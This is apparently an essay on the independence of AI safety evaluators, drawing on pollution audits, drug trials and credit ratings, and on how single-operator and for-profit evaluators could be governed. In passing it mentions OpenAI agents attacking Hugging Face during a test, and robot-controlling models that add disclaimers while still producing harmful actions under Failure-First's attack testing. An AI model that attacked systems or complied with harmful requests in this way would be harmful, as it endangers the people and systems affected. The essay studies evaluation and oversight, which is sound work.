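Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Random selection makes it unlikely that later differences between the two groups came from existing differences between the plants.

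The researchers made four changes at the selected plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random, in unannounced visits soon after the auditor's own.
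- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that had stayed under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not cluster there. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

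The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the selected plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate is also affected by a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. The reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme values, although they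 had reasons to think the high readings were real.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment compared the old system with one that made four changes at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Besides a new payer, the selected plants had auditors they had not chosen, higher fees and repeat checks. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for useful estimates.

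Some of the changes also depend on each other. If a pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept looking for lenient ones. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher fees and kept inventing readings. Repeat checks would have had less effect if a reputation for leniency had still brought in clients.

When the accuracy payments began in the second year, reported pollution at the selected plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise them separately, and something else may have changed at the same time.

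The trial therefore does not support using a pooled fund alone for AI evaluation. If developers paid into a fund but chose their own evaluators, they could still shop for a lenient one, which the Gujarat system stopped plants from doing.

### Company-funded drug trials

Medicine has far more data than either of the other fields, but most of it comes from comparing trials that differ in more than their funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, last updated in 2017) combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

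Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality. There were too few data on harmful side effects to draw a conclusion.

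Sponsored studies appeared to be conducted no worse than others by the usual measures. They did as well at randomising patients, for instance, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did (0.70 to 0.98).

The review cannot fully separate the sponsor's influence from its choice of what to test. A company may fund trials of drugs it already has good reason to believe in, or choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug or another of the same company's products. Companies could report the results of all these trials accurately and still avoid testing against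 a rival drug that might have done better.

Later studies deal with part of this problem by comparing trials of the same treatments. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that a psychiatric drug looked substantially more effective in trials sponsored by its manufacturer than in other trials comparing the same set of drugs. For example, according to ScienceBlog, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of three with other funding.

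Oostrom traces an important part of the difference to publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to stay unpublished. This bias can mislead doctors even if every published trial is sound. Registering trials in advance may help, because outsiders can then see which ones were never published.

A larger project, COMFIT, has collected 4,936 trials and compares those that tested similar treatments. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of the data in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The difference is modest, and 35% of the trials in the full collection did not report who funded them.

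Not every study finds a difference. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, puts the ratio at 1.01, or almost no difference, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias because one cannot assume that industry-funded studies produce different results. That is a fair objection to dismissing a particular trial because of who paid for it. It is weaker against an average difference across thousands of trials, especially as his evidence is a case study.

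### Can reputation keep a paid judge honest?

Defenders of client-paid ratings and audits argue that agencies and auditors depend on being trusted. Issuers buy ratings because investors trust them, so an agency that sold good grades to anyone would eventually lose its customers. An agency or auditor that thinks long term should therefore resist pressure from any single client.

A judge who cared only about money would soften a report if:

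income saved now > chance of exposure × income lost after exposure

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator expects to lose $400,000 if it publishes an unfavourable report, and $3 million of later business if readers discover that it softened the report. Softening is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 13% ($400,000 ÷ $3 million). If exposure would take five years and the evaluator values future income 10% less for each year of delay, the $3 million is worth about $1.8 million today, and the threshold rises to about 23%. Many evaluators would refuse on principle whatever the odds. For the others, the calculation shows only when the risk to their reputation gives them a financial reason to refuse.

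Reputation best keeps evaluators accurate when errors come to light quickly, readers can tell who made them, and the evaluator's future income depends on those readers. Almost none of these conditions held in Gujarat. The regulator thought the audits were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, while plants wanted a cheap report that showed them within pollution limits. An auditor could gain clients through a reputation for leniency. But Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

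Credit rating agencies failed badly before the 2008 crisis, even though their market has only a few evaluators, which should arguably make reputation a stronger incentive. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that did not get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed. By then, the agencies had already earned fees on the securities, and the investors bore the losses.

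People who rely on an evaluation sometimes correct for the evaluator's leniency themselves. Mählmann found that investors paid less for the bonds of firms that had long relationships with their rating agency than the firms' ratings would suggest. Investors could do this because bond prices, ratings and defaults are public and plentiful.

### How far do the comparisons apply to AI?

There is little direct evidence on AI evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* did not show whether any funder influenced a finding, and Dave and colleagues only ran a simulation. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, warn that evaluators chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient, but their evidence comes from the history of credit ratings. None of these papers compares results from evaluators who tested the same model but were paid by different parties.

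Such a study would be difficult because there are few evaluations. If half of independent evaluations were favourable and developer-paid ones were 1.27 times as likely to be, as in the drug studies, researchers would need a little over 200 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contained only about 166 external evaluations, and several evaluations of one model are not fully independent of each other.

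There are few AI developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client cannot easily replace it. Evaluators and developers will also deal with each other repeatedly, as the firms in Mählmann's study did with their rating agencies. Reputation may partly offset the resulting pressure to be lenient, because a developer that wants the public to trust its models has a reason to choose a respected evaluator. Whether this makes evaluators stricter depends on whether outsiders can recognise a lenient report.

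Repeating a test is often the simplest way to check a finding. In Gujarat's pollution audits, an engineering college could return to the same chimney within days and repeat the measurement. A second AI evaluator may be unable to get the same version of a model before release, let alone the same internal records. Repeat checks are feasible for some capability scores of released models, but much harder for findings about a company's internal safeguards.

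Bond ratings can also be checked against defaults, which show over time which agencies were right. A finding that a model would give little help to someone building a weapon may look correct for years only because nobody with the necessary skill has tried. Evidence of danger can appear sooner, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But the absence of an incident is little evidence that a reassuring report was accurate, so an evaluator who softened a report might never be caught.

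The effect in AI evaluation is unlikely to be the same size as in any of these fields. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category, whereas auditors in Gujarat routinely filed false reports and often charged too little to cover the cost of taking all the readings. Expert readers of AI evaluations would notice invented results sooner than Gujarat's regulator did, but they often cannot see the underlying data.

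The argument that payment improves information is also weaker for AI, because a developer can give an evaluator close access without paying a fee. If contracts gave rating agencies better access to companies, a developer's fee might also give an evaluator closer access to a model, but METR received employee-level access at Anthropic while refusing payment from AI companies.

Most of this evidence concerns payers who want good news, so it is weak evidence about an evaluator that replaces a developer's fees with grants from a foundation that is worried about AI and might prefer alarming results. The Egan-Jones study does at least suggest that a different payer can introduce a different bias.

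The drug studies suggest checking whether an evaluation's conclusions follow from its results, whoever paid for it. Sponsored trials met most of the usual standards of method, but conclusions agreed with results less often than in other trials. AI evaluators also draw conclusions from results when they infer risk from a capability score. If they publish their scores and methods, readers can check that inference without access to the model.

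## What is lost when one person runs the project, and what does a governing body add?

Published scores let readers check an evaluator's conclusions. Someone should also check those conclusions before publication, and someone has to decide what to do when the evaluator has a stake in the result. In a single-operator project, the person who ran the tests does both jobs and also negotiates the project's income, so a conflict of interest in one of her decisions can affect all the others.

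Suppose a robotics company offers the person running the project a contract a week before she plans to publish a critical test of its software. In a larger organisation, she could leave the decision to a colleague. On her own, she has to decide despite her conflict of interest, or give up either the contract or the test.

### How control works in a project of one

Failure-First looks for ways to make AI models misbehave, mainly models that control robots, vehicles and other machines (embodied AI). Adrian Wedd, who came to AI from Greenpeace and cybersecurity, runs the project from Cygnet in Tasmania and is the only human on it. The 16 other members on its team page, including an integrity director, a statistician and a commercial lead, are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that start with different instructions. Wedd sets the direction, reviews the findings, decides what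 to publish and takes responsibility for it.

The agents can probably catch some mistakes. One checks whether the evidence supports each claim, and another checks sample sizes and statistical tests. But they are software sessions, and they cannot refuse a contract, publish a finding that Wedd wants to hold back, or take over when he has a conflict of interest. An integrity director on a company's staff can complain to the board, or resign and explain why.

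A person who runs an evaluation project alone has more room for judgement in scoring than outsiders might expect. Failure-First graded 1,989 responses twice, once with simple rules and once with a language model, and the two methods agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.126, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In its tests of models that control robots, half of all verdicts were "partial", meaning that the model added a safety disclaimer but still produced the harmful action. Counting partial responses as failures makes the failure rate 50 percentage points higher than counting only full compliance. Both choices are defensible, so someone with an interest in the result could pick the convenient one without inventing any data. When one person runs the project, nobody else has to agree to that choice.

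Kalkar and colleagues endorse the rule that anyone who owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it. A large evaluator that follows this rule loses one tester, but a project run by one person has to give up the whole evaluation unless someone outside takes it over. The operator's investments therefore determine which companies the project can study.

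### Advantages that depend on having no income

Working alone has advantages. An operator with low costs can live on savings, with no client or investor to please, and can publish without waiting for a committee. By its own count, Failure-First had gathered 135,623 results from 236 models by early 2026 without funding from AI developers. That is a lot of testing for one person with software agents, although the count doesn't measure the quality of the tests.

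Failure-First describes a "structural paradox" in which independence is easiest to achieve when resources are scarcest. There is little paradox in this, because a project with no revenue has none to lose. Its freedom from clients comes from its financial model, and no rule or second person preserves that freedom when the model changes.

Failure-First has begun to offer paid work. Its *Introducing Structured Safety Assessments for Embodied AI* advertises assessments for 5,000 to 50,000 Australian dollars and monitoring for 2,000 to 5,000 a month. A second price list goes up to A$150,000 for a full programme of attacks on a client's system. The project's *AI Safety Vendor Landscape* describes it as "bootstrapped", lists its pricing model as consulting and licensing, and assigns each competitor a "threat level". None of the service pages names a client or reports any income, so the project may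 not have sold anything yet.

The first client of a project like this would supply all of its revenue, but Failure-First's own criteria, which the next part of this section lists, cap each source at 30%. A project with clients of equal size needs at least four to meet that limit. One A$150,000 contract would require another A$350,000 from elsewhere, or seven of the A$50,000 assessments on the same list. On the Failure-First timetable, the large contract would take 8 to 12 weeks and each assessment 4 to 6, for a total of 36 to 54 weeks if one person does them in turn. The operator would have to break the limit, fill the year with paid work or hire people. Hiring would add monthly salaries and end the low costs that let the project refuse clients.

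The same page grades models by six named developers, from an A for Zhipu's GLM-5 to a C+ for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super. Each grade rests on only 10 to 67 usable responses, and Failure-First warns that the grades are directional. A model that resists ten out of ten attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 28%, based on a standard 95% confidence interval. Grades this uncertain are easy to revise in good faith. If any of the six developers became a client, Wedd would decide whether to revise its grade while negotiating its contract. There is no sign that he has changed a grade for such a reason.

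Wedd would also negotiate with clients about publication, since under the terms on its services page, Failure-First reports vulnerabilities to the client first and agrees with the client when to make findings public. It sells advice alongside safety audits, and its preparation for certification includes a plan for fixing the faults it finds. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, because American law bars financial auditors from similar combinations. A firm could at least put its advisers and testers in separate departments, which a single operator cannot do.

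### How Failure-First scores itself

In a 2026 blog post, Failure-First proposed seven criteria for judging how independent an AI safety organisation is. The criteria apply to developers and government bodies as well as evaluators.

| Criterion | What it requires | Failure-First's account of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue independence | No customer, funder or other source supplies more than 30% of operating revenue | Self-funded, but nobody has verified this |
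| Governance separation | A body insulated from revenue decisions makes the decisions about safety evaluation | No formal safety governance body |
| Mandatory independent audit | Outsiders regularly audit the evaluations, the safety constraints and any changes to those constraints | No audit so far |
| Constraint transparency | The organisation publishes its safety constraints and discloses changes within 30 days | Constraints published |
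| Research agenda independence | Major sources of revenue do not determine what it studies | Self-directed |
| Incident reporting | It runs or joins a system that records when someone tests, enforces or relaxes safety constraints | Does not operate one |
| Competitive dynamics disclosure | It discloses when competition has influenced decisions about safety constraints | Not commercially active enough for this to apply meaningfully |

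Each criterion is worth three points if outsiders have verified that the organisation meets it, two if the organisation reports meeting it, one if it meets it partially and none if there is no evidence, for a maximum of 21. Failure-First gives itself about 9 and argues that anyone who proposes such a framework should apply it to themselves. It deserves some credit for this and for stating plainly that it has no governing body. However, the score is of little use for comparing it with other organisations.

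The most obvious problem is that Failure-First wrote the criteria, chose the scale, scored every organisation and ranked itself first. In its longer report of 24 March 2026, which covers 17 organisations, Failure-First acknowledges that a single project did all the scoring and that its own scores are particularly open to doubt. It did not interview anyone at the other organisations. A closing note states that an AI agent produced the report and that human researchers should review it before anyone bases policy on it. Wedd is the only human on the project, so the only person inside it who could do that review is the one whose own work was scored favourably.

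The scale also gives generous credit for unsupported claims. An organisation that reported meeting all seven criteria, without any outside check, would score 14 out of 21, which Failure-First labels "moderate". One that had made real but incomplete progress on all seven would score 7.

The post doesn't give a score for each criterion, so it is hard to see where all 9 points come from. Reported but unverified success on revenue, constraints and research agenda would be worth 6 in total. The project has had no audit and has no incident reporting system, so most of the other 3 points seem to come from governance separation and competitive disclosure. Yet it has no governance body and, by its own account, competition barely applies to it yet. It may have scored itself more generously on another criterion.

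On a separate measure, disclosure, Failure-First scored high: outsiders could use public information to answer 5 of 12 questions about its independence, against a median of 2 for the 17 organisations. Its own report attributes this to "trivial computability". When a project has one person and no revenue, it is easy to work out its largest client's share of revenue or how many of its staff used to work for developers. Once Failure-First has clients and employees, it will have to publish such facts deliberately to keep the same mark.

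The scores for other organisations are inconsistent too. According to the blog post, no AI safety organisation scored above 6 as of March 2026, which must exclude Failure-First itself. The report from the same month gives outside evaluators between 5 and 7 and government bodies between 4 and 7. The one-point difference would matter little if readers could trace it, but the report gives only a range for each group, so they can't tell whose score differs or why.

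Failure-First estimates that METR gets 30% to 50% of its revenue from the developers it evaluates, based on "publicly disclosed contracts and grants". But METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, and Barnes has written that it has not accepted payment from developers for running evaluations. To supply 30% to 50% of METR's revenue in 2024, developers would have had to add roughly $5.8 million to $13.6 million to that year's contributions. METR's free model access might be worth that much, but it is neither a contract nor a grant. METR's denial is a claim about itself, but it is specific, and any developer that had paid METR could easily contradict it. Failure-First's estimate looks like a mistake, and it probably lowered METR's score.

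The 30% limit on revenue has less support than Failure-First suggests. The report attributes it to limits on audit fees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron scandal, and to rules on funding drug trials. The sections of the Act that it cites, 201 to 206, restrict what else auditors may sell to a client, make lead partners rotate and delay auditors' moves into senior jobs at clients. They don't cap one client's share of an auditor's fees. Drug companies routinely fund entire trials, and the research on sponsorship compares sponsored trials with others, so it cannot show that anything changes at 30%. The nearest match is the international code of ethics for accountants, which sets thresholds of 30% for ordinary audit clients and 15% for listed companies and others of public interest, mainly to trigger an outside review when an accounting firm exceeds them for several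 years. A 30% limit may still be sensible, but it is a judgement rather than an established finding.

Several of the criteria also suit developers better than evaluators. Constraint transparency, incident reporting and competitive disclosure all concern safety constraints, such as a ban on using a model to direct weapons. A developer that sells models has many such constraints and may be tempted to relax them. These three criteria account for 9 of an evaluator's 21 possible points, even though an evaluator has few such constraints.

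The scorecard also misses a non-financial dependence. Failure-First relies on Anthropic's software for most of its work, and a Claude model graded the responses behind its published safety grades. No Claude model was among the six graded, but the March report gives Anthropic the highest mark of any organisation for its ability to halt a release on safety grounds. The agent that produced the report was presumably a Claude session. The mark may be fair, since it rests on Anthropic's public refusal to drop restrictions on military use of its models. Failure-First gave itself 2.5 out of 3 for avoiding reliance on an evaluated company's own models, a score that an outside reviewer would probably have questioned.

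The exercise is best read as Failure-First's description of itself. It is reliable evidence that the project had no separate governing body, no audit and no outside funder when it wrote the post, but it does not show that the project is more independent than METR or anyone else.

### The powers that a governing body needs

A governing body is separate from the people who run the evaluations and can approve, refuse or overrule their decisions. Its power to act without the director's permission matters more than its title.

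The governing body should have the power to approve or reject large contracts before anyone signs them, because if it first learns of a contract after the signature, it can only comment on it. If the director of a small evaluator wants to accept A$150,000 from a robotics company, for example, the body can ask which public work the contract would delay, whether the evaluator has already tested that company's products and what the client may keep secret.

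A company may argue that a finding is wrong, or an employee may complain that the director has buried one. For licensed evaluators, Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel with no part in the original evaluation should hear technical disputes with companies, and that any unresolved disagreement should stay visible in the record. A small evaluator can do something similar without a licensing scheme. Its governing body would appoint a competent reviewer who had no part in the evaluation, and check that the evaluator followed its own rules. The governing body should not rescore the results itself, because that would give one more party the power to soften them. It is also safer for the governing body to have the power to order publication than the power to prevent it.

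The body must also be able to remove the director, who could otherwise ignore its other decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within days and most of the board was replaced. Failure-First counts this as a case in which a nonprofit board's formal authority was insufficient. A small evaluator may depend on its founder even more than OpenAI did on Altman. If the founder personally owns the website, the data and the accounts with model providers, and is the only person whom developers and donors know, a board that dismisses her may be left with nothing to run. The organisation should therefore own these assets from the start.

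Finally, the governing body needs to see the accounts, including contracts, bank statements and a record of free model access. It also needs to know about the director's shares and outside work. A summary from the director is a poor substitute because she could hide her dependence on one client by describing five contracts with its subsidiaries as five clients.

### Where a second decision-maker can come from

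A single operator can bring in other people in several ways, which give them very different powers.

| Arrangement | Can it refuse a contract? | Who settles a disputed finding? | Can it remove the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity board | Yes | The board, or a reviewer it appoints | Yes |
| Fiscal sponsor that fully hosts the project | Yes | Usually the operator | Yes |
| Advisory board | No | The operator | No |
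| ISO/IEC 17065 | Its impartiality mechanism can object and alert outsiders | Someone who took no part in the evaluation | No |
| Health Effects Institute committees | No, they choose and review research | A separate committee publishes its own assessment | No |

A charity board has the broadest powers because the law gives its members authority over the organisation and duties towards it. They can appoint and dismiss the director, set her pay and approve the budget. But becoming a charity doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion. Some American states allow a nonprofit corporation to have a single board member, and where the law requires more, the founder often chooses the first ones.

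Fiscal sponsorship is quicker to set up. In its fullest form, the project becomes legally part of an established charity. The sponsor holds the money, keeps the books, signs the contracts and employs the operator, usually in return for a percentage of the project's income. It can refuse payments that break its rules, and it can dismiss the operator. In a looser form, the project stays a separate organisation, and the sponsor only receives donations on its behalf and passes them on. The sponsor controls how the project spends those donations but has little say over contracts the project signs itself.

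Most sponsors host many unrelated projects and cannot judge whether a test of a language model was fair. A sponsor that takes 10% of income also has a small reason to approve an A$150,000 contract, because it would earn A$15,000. It has a reason to prefer mild reports too, since it would share the legal risk if a developer sued over a harsh one. Fiscal sponsorship is a good way to separate the operator from the bank account, but she still largely controls the findings.

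An advisory board has no power to block decisions. Its members can offer expert criticism, which a charity board of accountants and lawyers might not be able to do, and they can resign publicly. In 2022, nine of the twelve members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for a Taser-equipped drone against the board's advice. Axon paused the plan because the resignations were embarrassing, but members can resign only once. Well-known advisers may also lead readers to think that somebody is overseeing an evaluator when nobody has the authority to do so.

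ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services, addresses conflicts of interest at two levels. The certifier must have a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, often a committee, in which no single interest dominates. The committee must have access to the information it needs. If managers reject its advice, its members may act independently, for instance by informing the authorities. The standard also requires at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review the results and decide whether to certify the product.

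No one can meet that last requirement alone, though a small certifier could contract a second person to make the decisions. The standard also forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients, so they could not sell a test together with advice on passing it. The standard only partly fits AI evaluation, because certification checks a product against fixed requirements, while most AI evaluations estimate a risk that has no agreed pass mark. Failure-First does not claim to follow the standard. It says that it doesn't certify systems as safe and that its reports are evidence for the bodies that assess whether a product complies with the law. Even without a certificate, it would still be useful for one person to run the tests and another to decide whether the results support the stated level of risk.

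The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies how air pollution affects health, separates two other roles, overseeing research and reviewing it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the institute is funded jointly by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. Its Research Committee and Review Committee work independently of these sponsors and of each other. The Research Committee selects and oversees studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in that work, examines each finished study and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with it. People who have chosen a study and supported it for years naturally hope that it succeeds, so the institute asks others to judge the result.

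The institute tested this arrangement well when it commissioned a reanalysis of two American studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to early death. Industry critics had challenged the regulations that relied on those studies. The results, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings, even though carmakers paid part of the institute's budget. One case cannot show that the committees caused that outcome. The joint funding probably helped too, because the regulator and the regulated industry would have objected to opposite kinds of bias. A single operator can't reproduce the funding, but she can copy the published commentary by asking an outsider to write one for each major report.

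### How governing bodies fail

A board with full formal powers may still not use them. Founders tend to recruit people they know and trust, and the AI safety field is small. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and cite a warning that shared social circles and similar views of risk could produce an ideological "monoculture". Even honest friends of the founder may share her assumptions about which risks deserve testing, and they will find it harder to dismiss her. An auditor or a lawyer from outside the field might ask more basic questions, such as why one company's report took six months longer than the others.

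Fixed terms help because members don't need the director's goodwill to stay. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, has a similar protection. A trust holds the board members' contracts, and it can't end a contract without the agreement of trustees who serve fixed terms. Meta put $130 million into the trust to cover six years and cannot take it back. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, the board still relies entirely on Meta for further funding. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision, but it could decline to fund the board's next few years.

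A foundation that supplies most of an evaluator's budget may ask for a seat on the board. Its nominee will probably read the accounts carefully and may know the subject better than the other members. But she has a conflict of interest when the board discusses whether to study a risk that the foundation considers unimportant, or whether to publish a report about a company in which it owns shares. If funders nominate two of three members and both withdraw because of such conflicts, the third decides alone. If the third member is the operator, the decision is made by the same person who would have made it without a board. Either a majority of members without ties to the operator or the funders, or a rule that the operator attends meetings without a vote, would prevent this.

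Board members who have no such ties can still fail because they lack information. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's safety commission relied on self-assessments by TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, because the commission could not make its own, according to Failure-First. An evaluator's board is in a similar position if it meets four times a year and reads only the director's summary. It will see the published reports, but not the test that the director dropped after a call from a client. The board can ask for a list of every evaluation that was started, with a reason for each one that was not published. It can also speak to testers and clients without the director present. A complete list is even more important in a single-operator project, because there are no other testers to ask.

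Even a well-informed board may allow a conflict of interest if its members do not want a confrontation. Enron's directors knew that its finance chief wanted to run private partnerships that would do business with the company. They waived the company's code of conduct to let him, and the partnerships later contributed to Enron's collapse. A board is most likely to refuse an attractive deal that creates a conflict of interest if its rules leave little room for exceptions and it has to publish any it makes.

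### What one person can do without a board

A full board takes time and money that a small project may not have. Kalkar and colleagues accept that licensed evaluators might include individual consultants, and suggest lighter duties for small evaluators, such as detailed protocols and declarations of conflicts of interest instead of a compliance team. A single operator can adopt these measures without waiting for a licensing scheme, and can also give a few outsiders narrow but real powers.

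A sole operator can ask outside reviewers to check her scoring. They should agree to do it before anyone knows the results, and their fee should be the same whatever they conclude. For a large test, the operator can give a reviewer 200 randomly chosen responses, with the developers' names removed, to grade again. A sample of that size would estimate the rate of disagreement between the two graders to within about 7 percentage points. The operator can then publish that rate and the reviewer's comments alongside the report. This would reveal careless or slanted grading, but not a decision to leave a company's model out of the test.

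A public protocol limits the choices that the operator can make after seeing the results. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recording a plan before testing begins. The plan should state the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The evaluator should record and justify any later changes, and reports should separate planned tests from exploratory ones. If the plan states whether a partial response counts as a failure, readers can see if the operator later adopts a more lenient rule.

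Outsiders can repeat the calculations if the operator publishes the underlying data without anything dangerous, such as working instructions for an attack. Failure-First already publishes its methodology and states that outsiders can audit its agents' work in the version history of its files. However, it supplies the full document behind its seven criteria, including the scoring questions, only on request. Publishing that document with a mark for each criterion would let anyone check the score of 9 out of 21.

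Even with reviewers and protocols, the operator still decides what happens when she has a conflict of interest. She can name one person in advance to decide instead. A written agreement should list when this person takes over, such as when a company under test offers the operator a contract, when she owns its shares or when she has applied for a job there. It should also prevent the operator from dismissing the decision-maker during a dispute. The decision-maker should know enough about AI testing to judge the evidence and earn nothing from the project beyond a flat fee.

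The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the operator could fail to mention a conflict. She can reduce that risk by publishing her clients, income and relevant investments on fixed dates, so that others can notice a case she should have referred. She can also name the deputy in every contract, so that clients know who will decide about publication if a dispute arises. And she can give the deputy a copy of the results before negotiations begin, with permission to publish them. If the operator then ignores the deputy's decision, the deputy can publish the findings without a seat on a board.

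## What changes when an evaluator takes investors or sells products?

An evaluator that sells shares gives investors a claim on its profits and usually some say in its decisions. Some founders sell shares through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC. The conversion involved several decisions, each of which creates its own conflict of interest.

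| Step | Conflict it creates | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to convert | The founders who recommend it will usually own shares | Approval by people who will own none |
| Setting up the company | Directors must consider shareholders as well as the mission | A specific public purpose in the charter |
| Buying the charity's assets | The same people may represent both buyer and seller | An outside valuation and a published price |
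| Selling shares | Investors want growth and may also own shares in developers | Disclosure of the owners and their other holdings |
| Launching products | Findings can raise or lower sales | Separate teams, and reports that disclose which developers are customers |
| Appointing directors | Founders and investors usually choose the board | Independent directors who can block certain decisions |

### Reasons for converting

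Apollo Research (2026) wrote that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and that, as a nonprofit, it would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It also expects the safety of advanced AI to become a large market and intends to help shape that market.

A nonprofit can meet growing demand by charging for evaluations and hiring people with the fees, and Apollo already asked its clients to pay a fair market price. But a nonprofit can't sell shares, so it may struggle to pay for a year or two of product development before the first sale. It also can't offer its staff shares the way AI developers do. Apollo's argument is therefore stronger for products than for evaluations. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million without selling shares, though probably few other evaluators could do that. Apollo gave no figures for the work it had turned down, so outsiders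 can't tell how much demand went unmet.

Apollo Research's conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC) should not have surprised donors. When Apollo launched in May 2023, hosted by the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, it still needed $1.4 million for its first year and was already considering becoming a PBC. It wrote that the choice would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that made AI safer. Ideally, it wanted donors or governments to pay for everything, and it warned that trying to maximise profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives". Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) later recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support. Apollo says it told the foundations it dealt with that it might convert, so a foundation that objected could have attached conditions to its grant.

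Slow grants can also push an organisation to convert to a for-profit company. Luthien, a small organisation that builds tools for AI coding agents, wrote that it converted because grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to shape. It was still waiting for American tax authorities to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible. It had also joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies, so the programme's entry rule helped determine Luthien's legal form.

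### What PBC status requires

Luthien incorporated in Delaware. Apollo's announcement did not name a state. A Delaware public benefit corporation must state at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

The law does not say how much weight directors must give each interest. A director meets the duty if her decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Suppose a client that supplies a third of an evaluator's revenue asks it to delay a critical report by six months. The directors could lawfully refuse and lose the client, but they could probably also lawfully agree. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives them more freedom to put the public first but does not require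 them to.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so donors, AI users and employees without shares can't. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. Those who can sue would often profit from the decision they would be challenging. If they had also used their votes to delay the report, nobody with standing would want to sue. No official routinely checks how a Delaware PBC balances its interests, whereas a state attorney general can act against a charity whose directors misuse its assets.

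A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require that. The board and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove the public purpose. An evaluator can make its PBC status more binding by writing a precise promise into its charter, such as to publish safety findings whoever the client is, and requiring a larger majority to change it. Anyone can obtain the charter from the state and compare it with the company's conduct.

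### Buying what donors paid for

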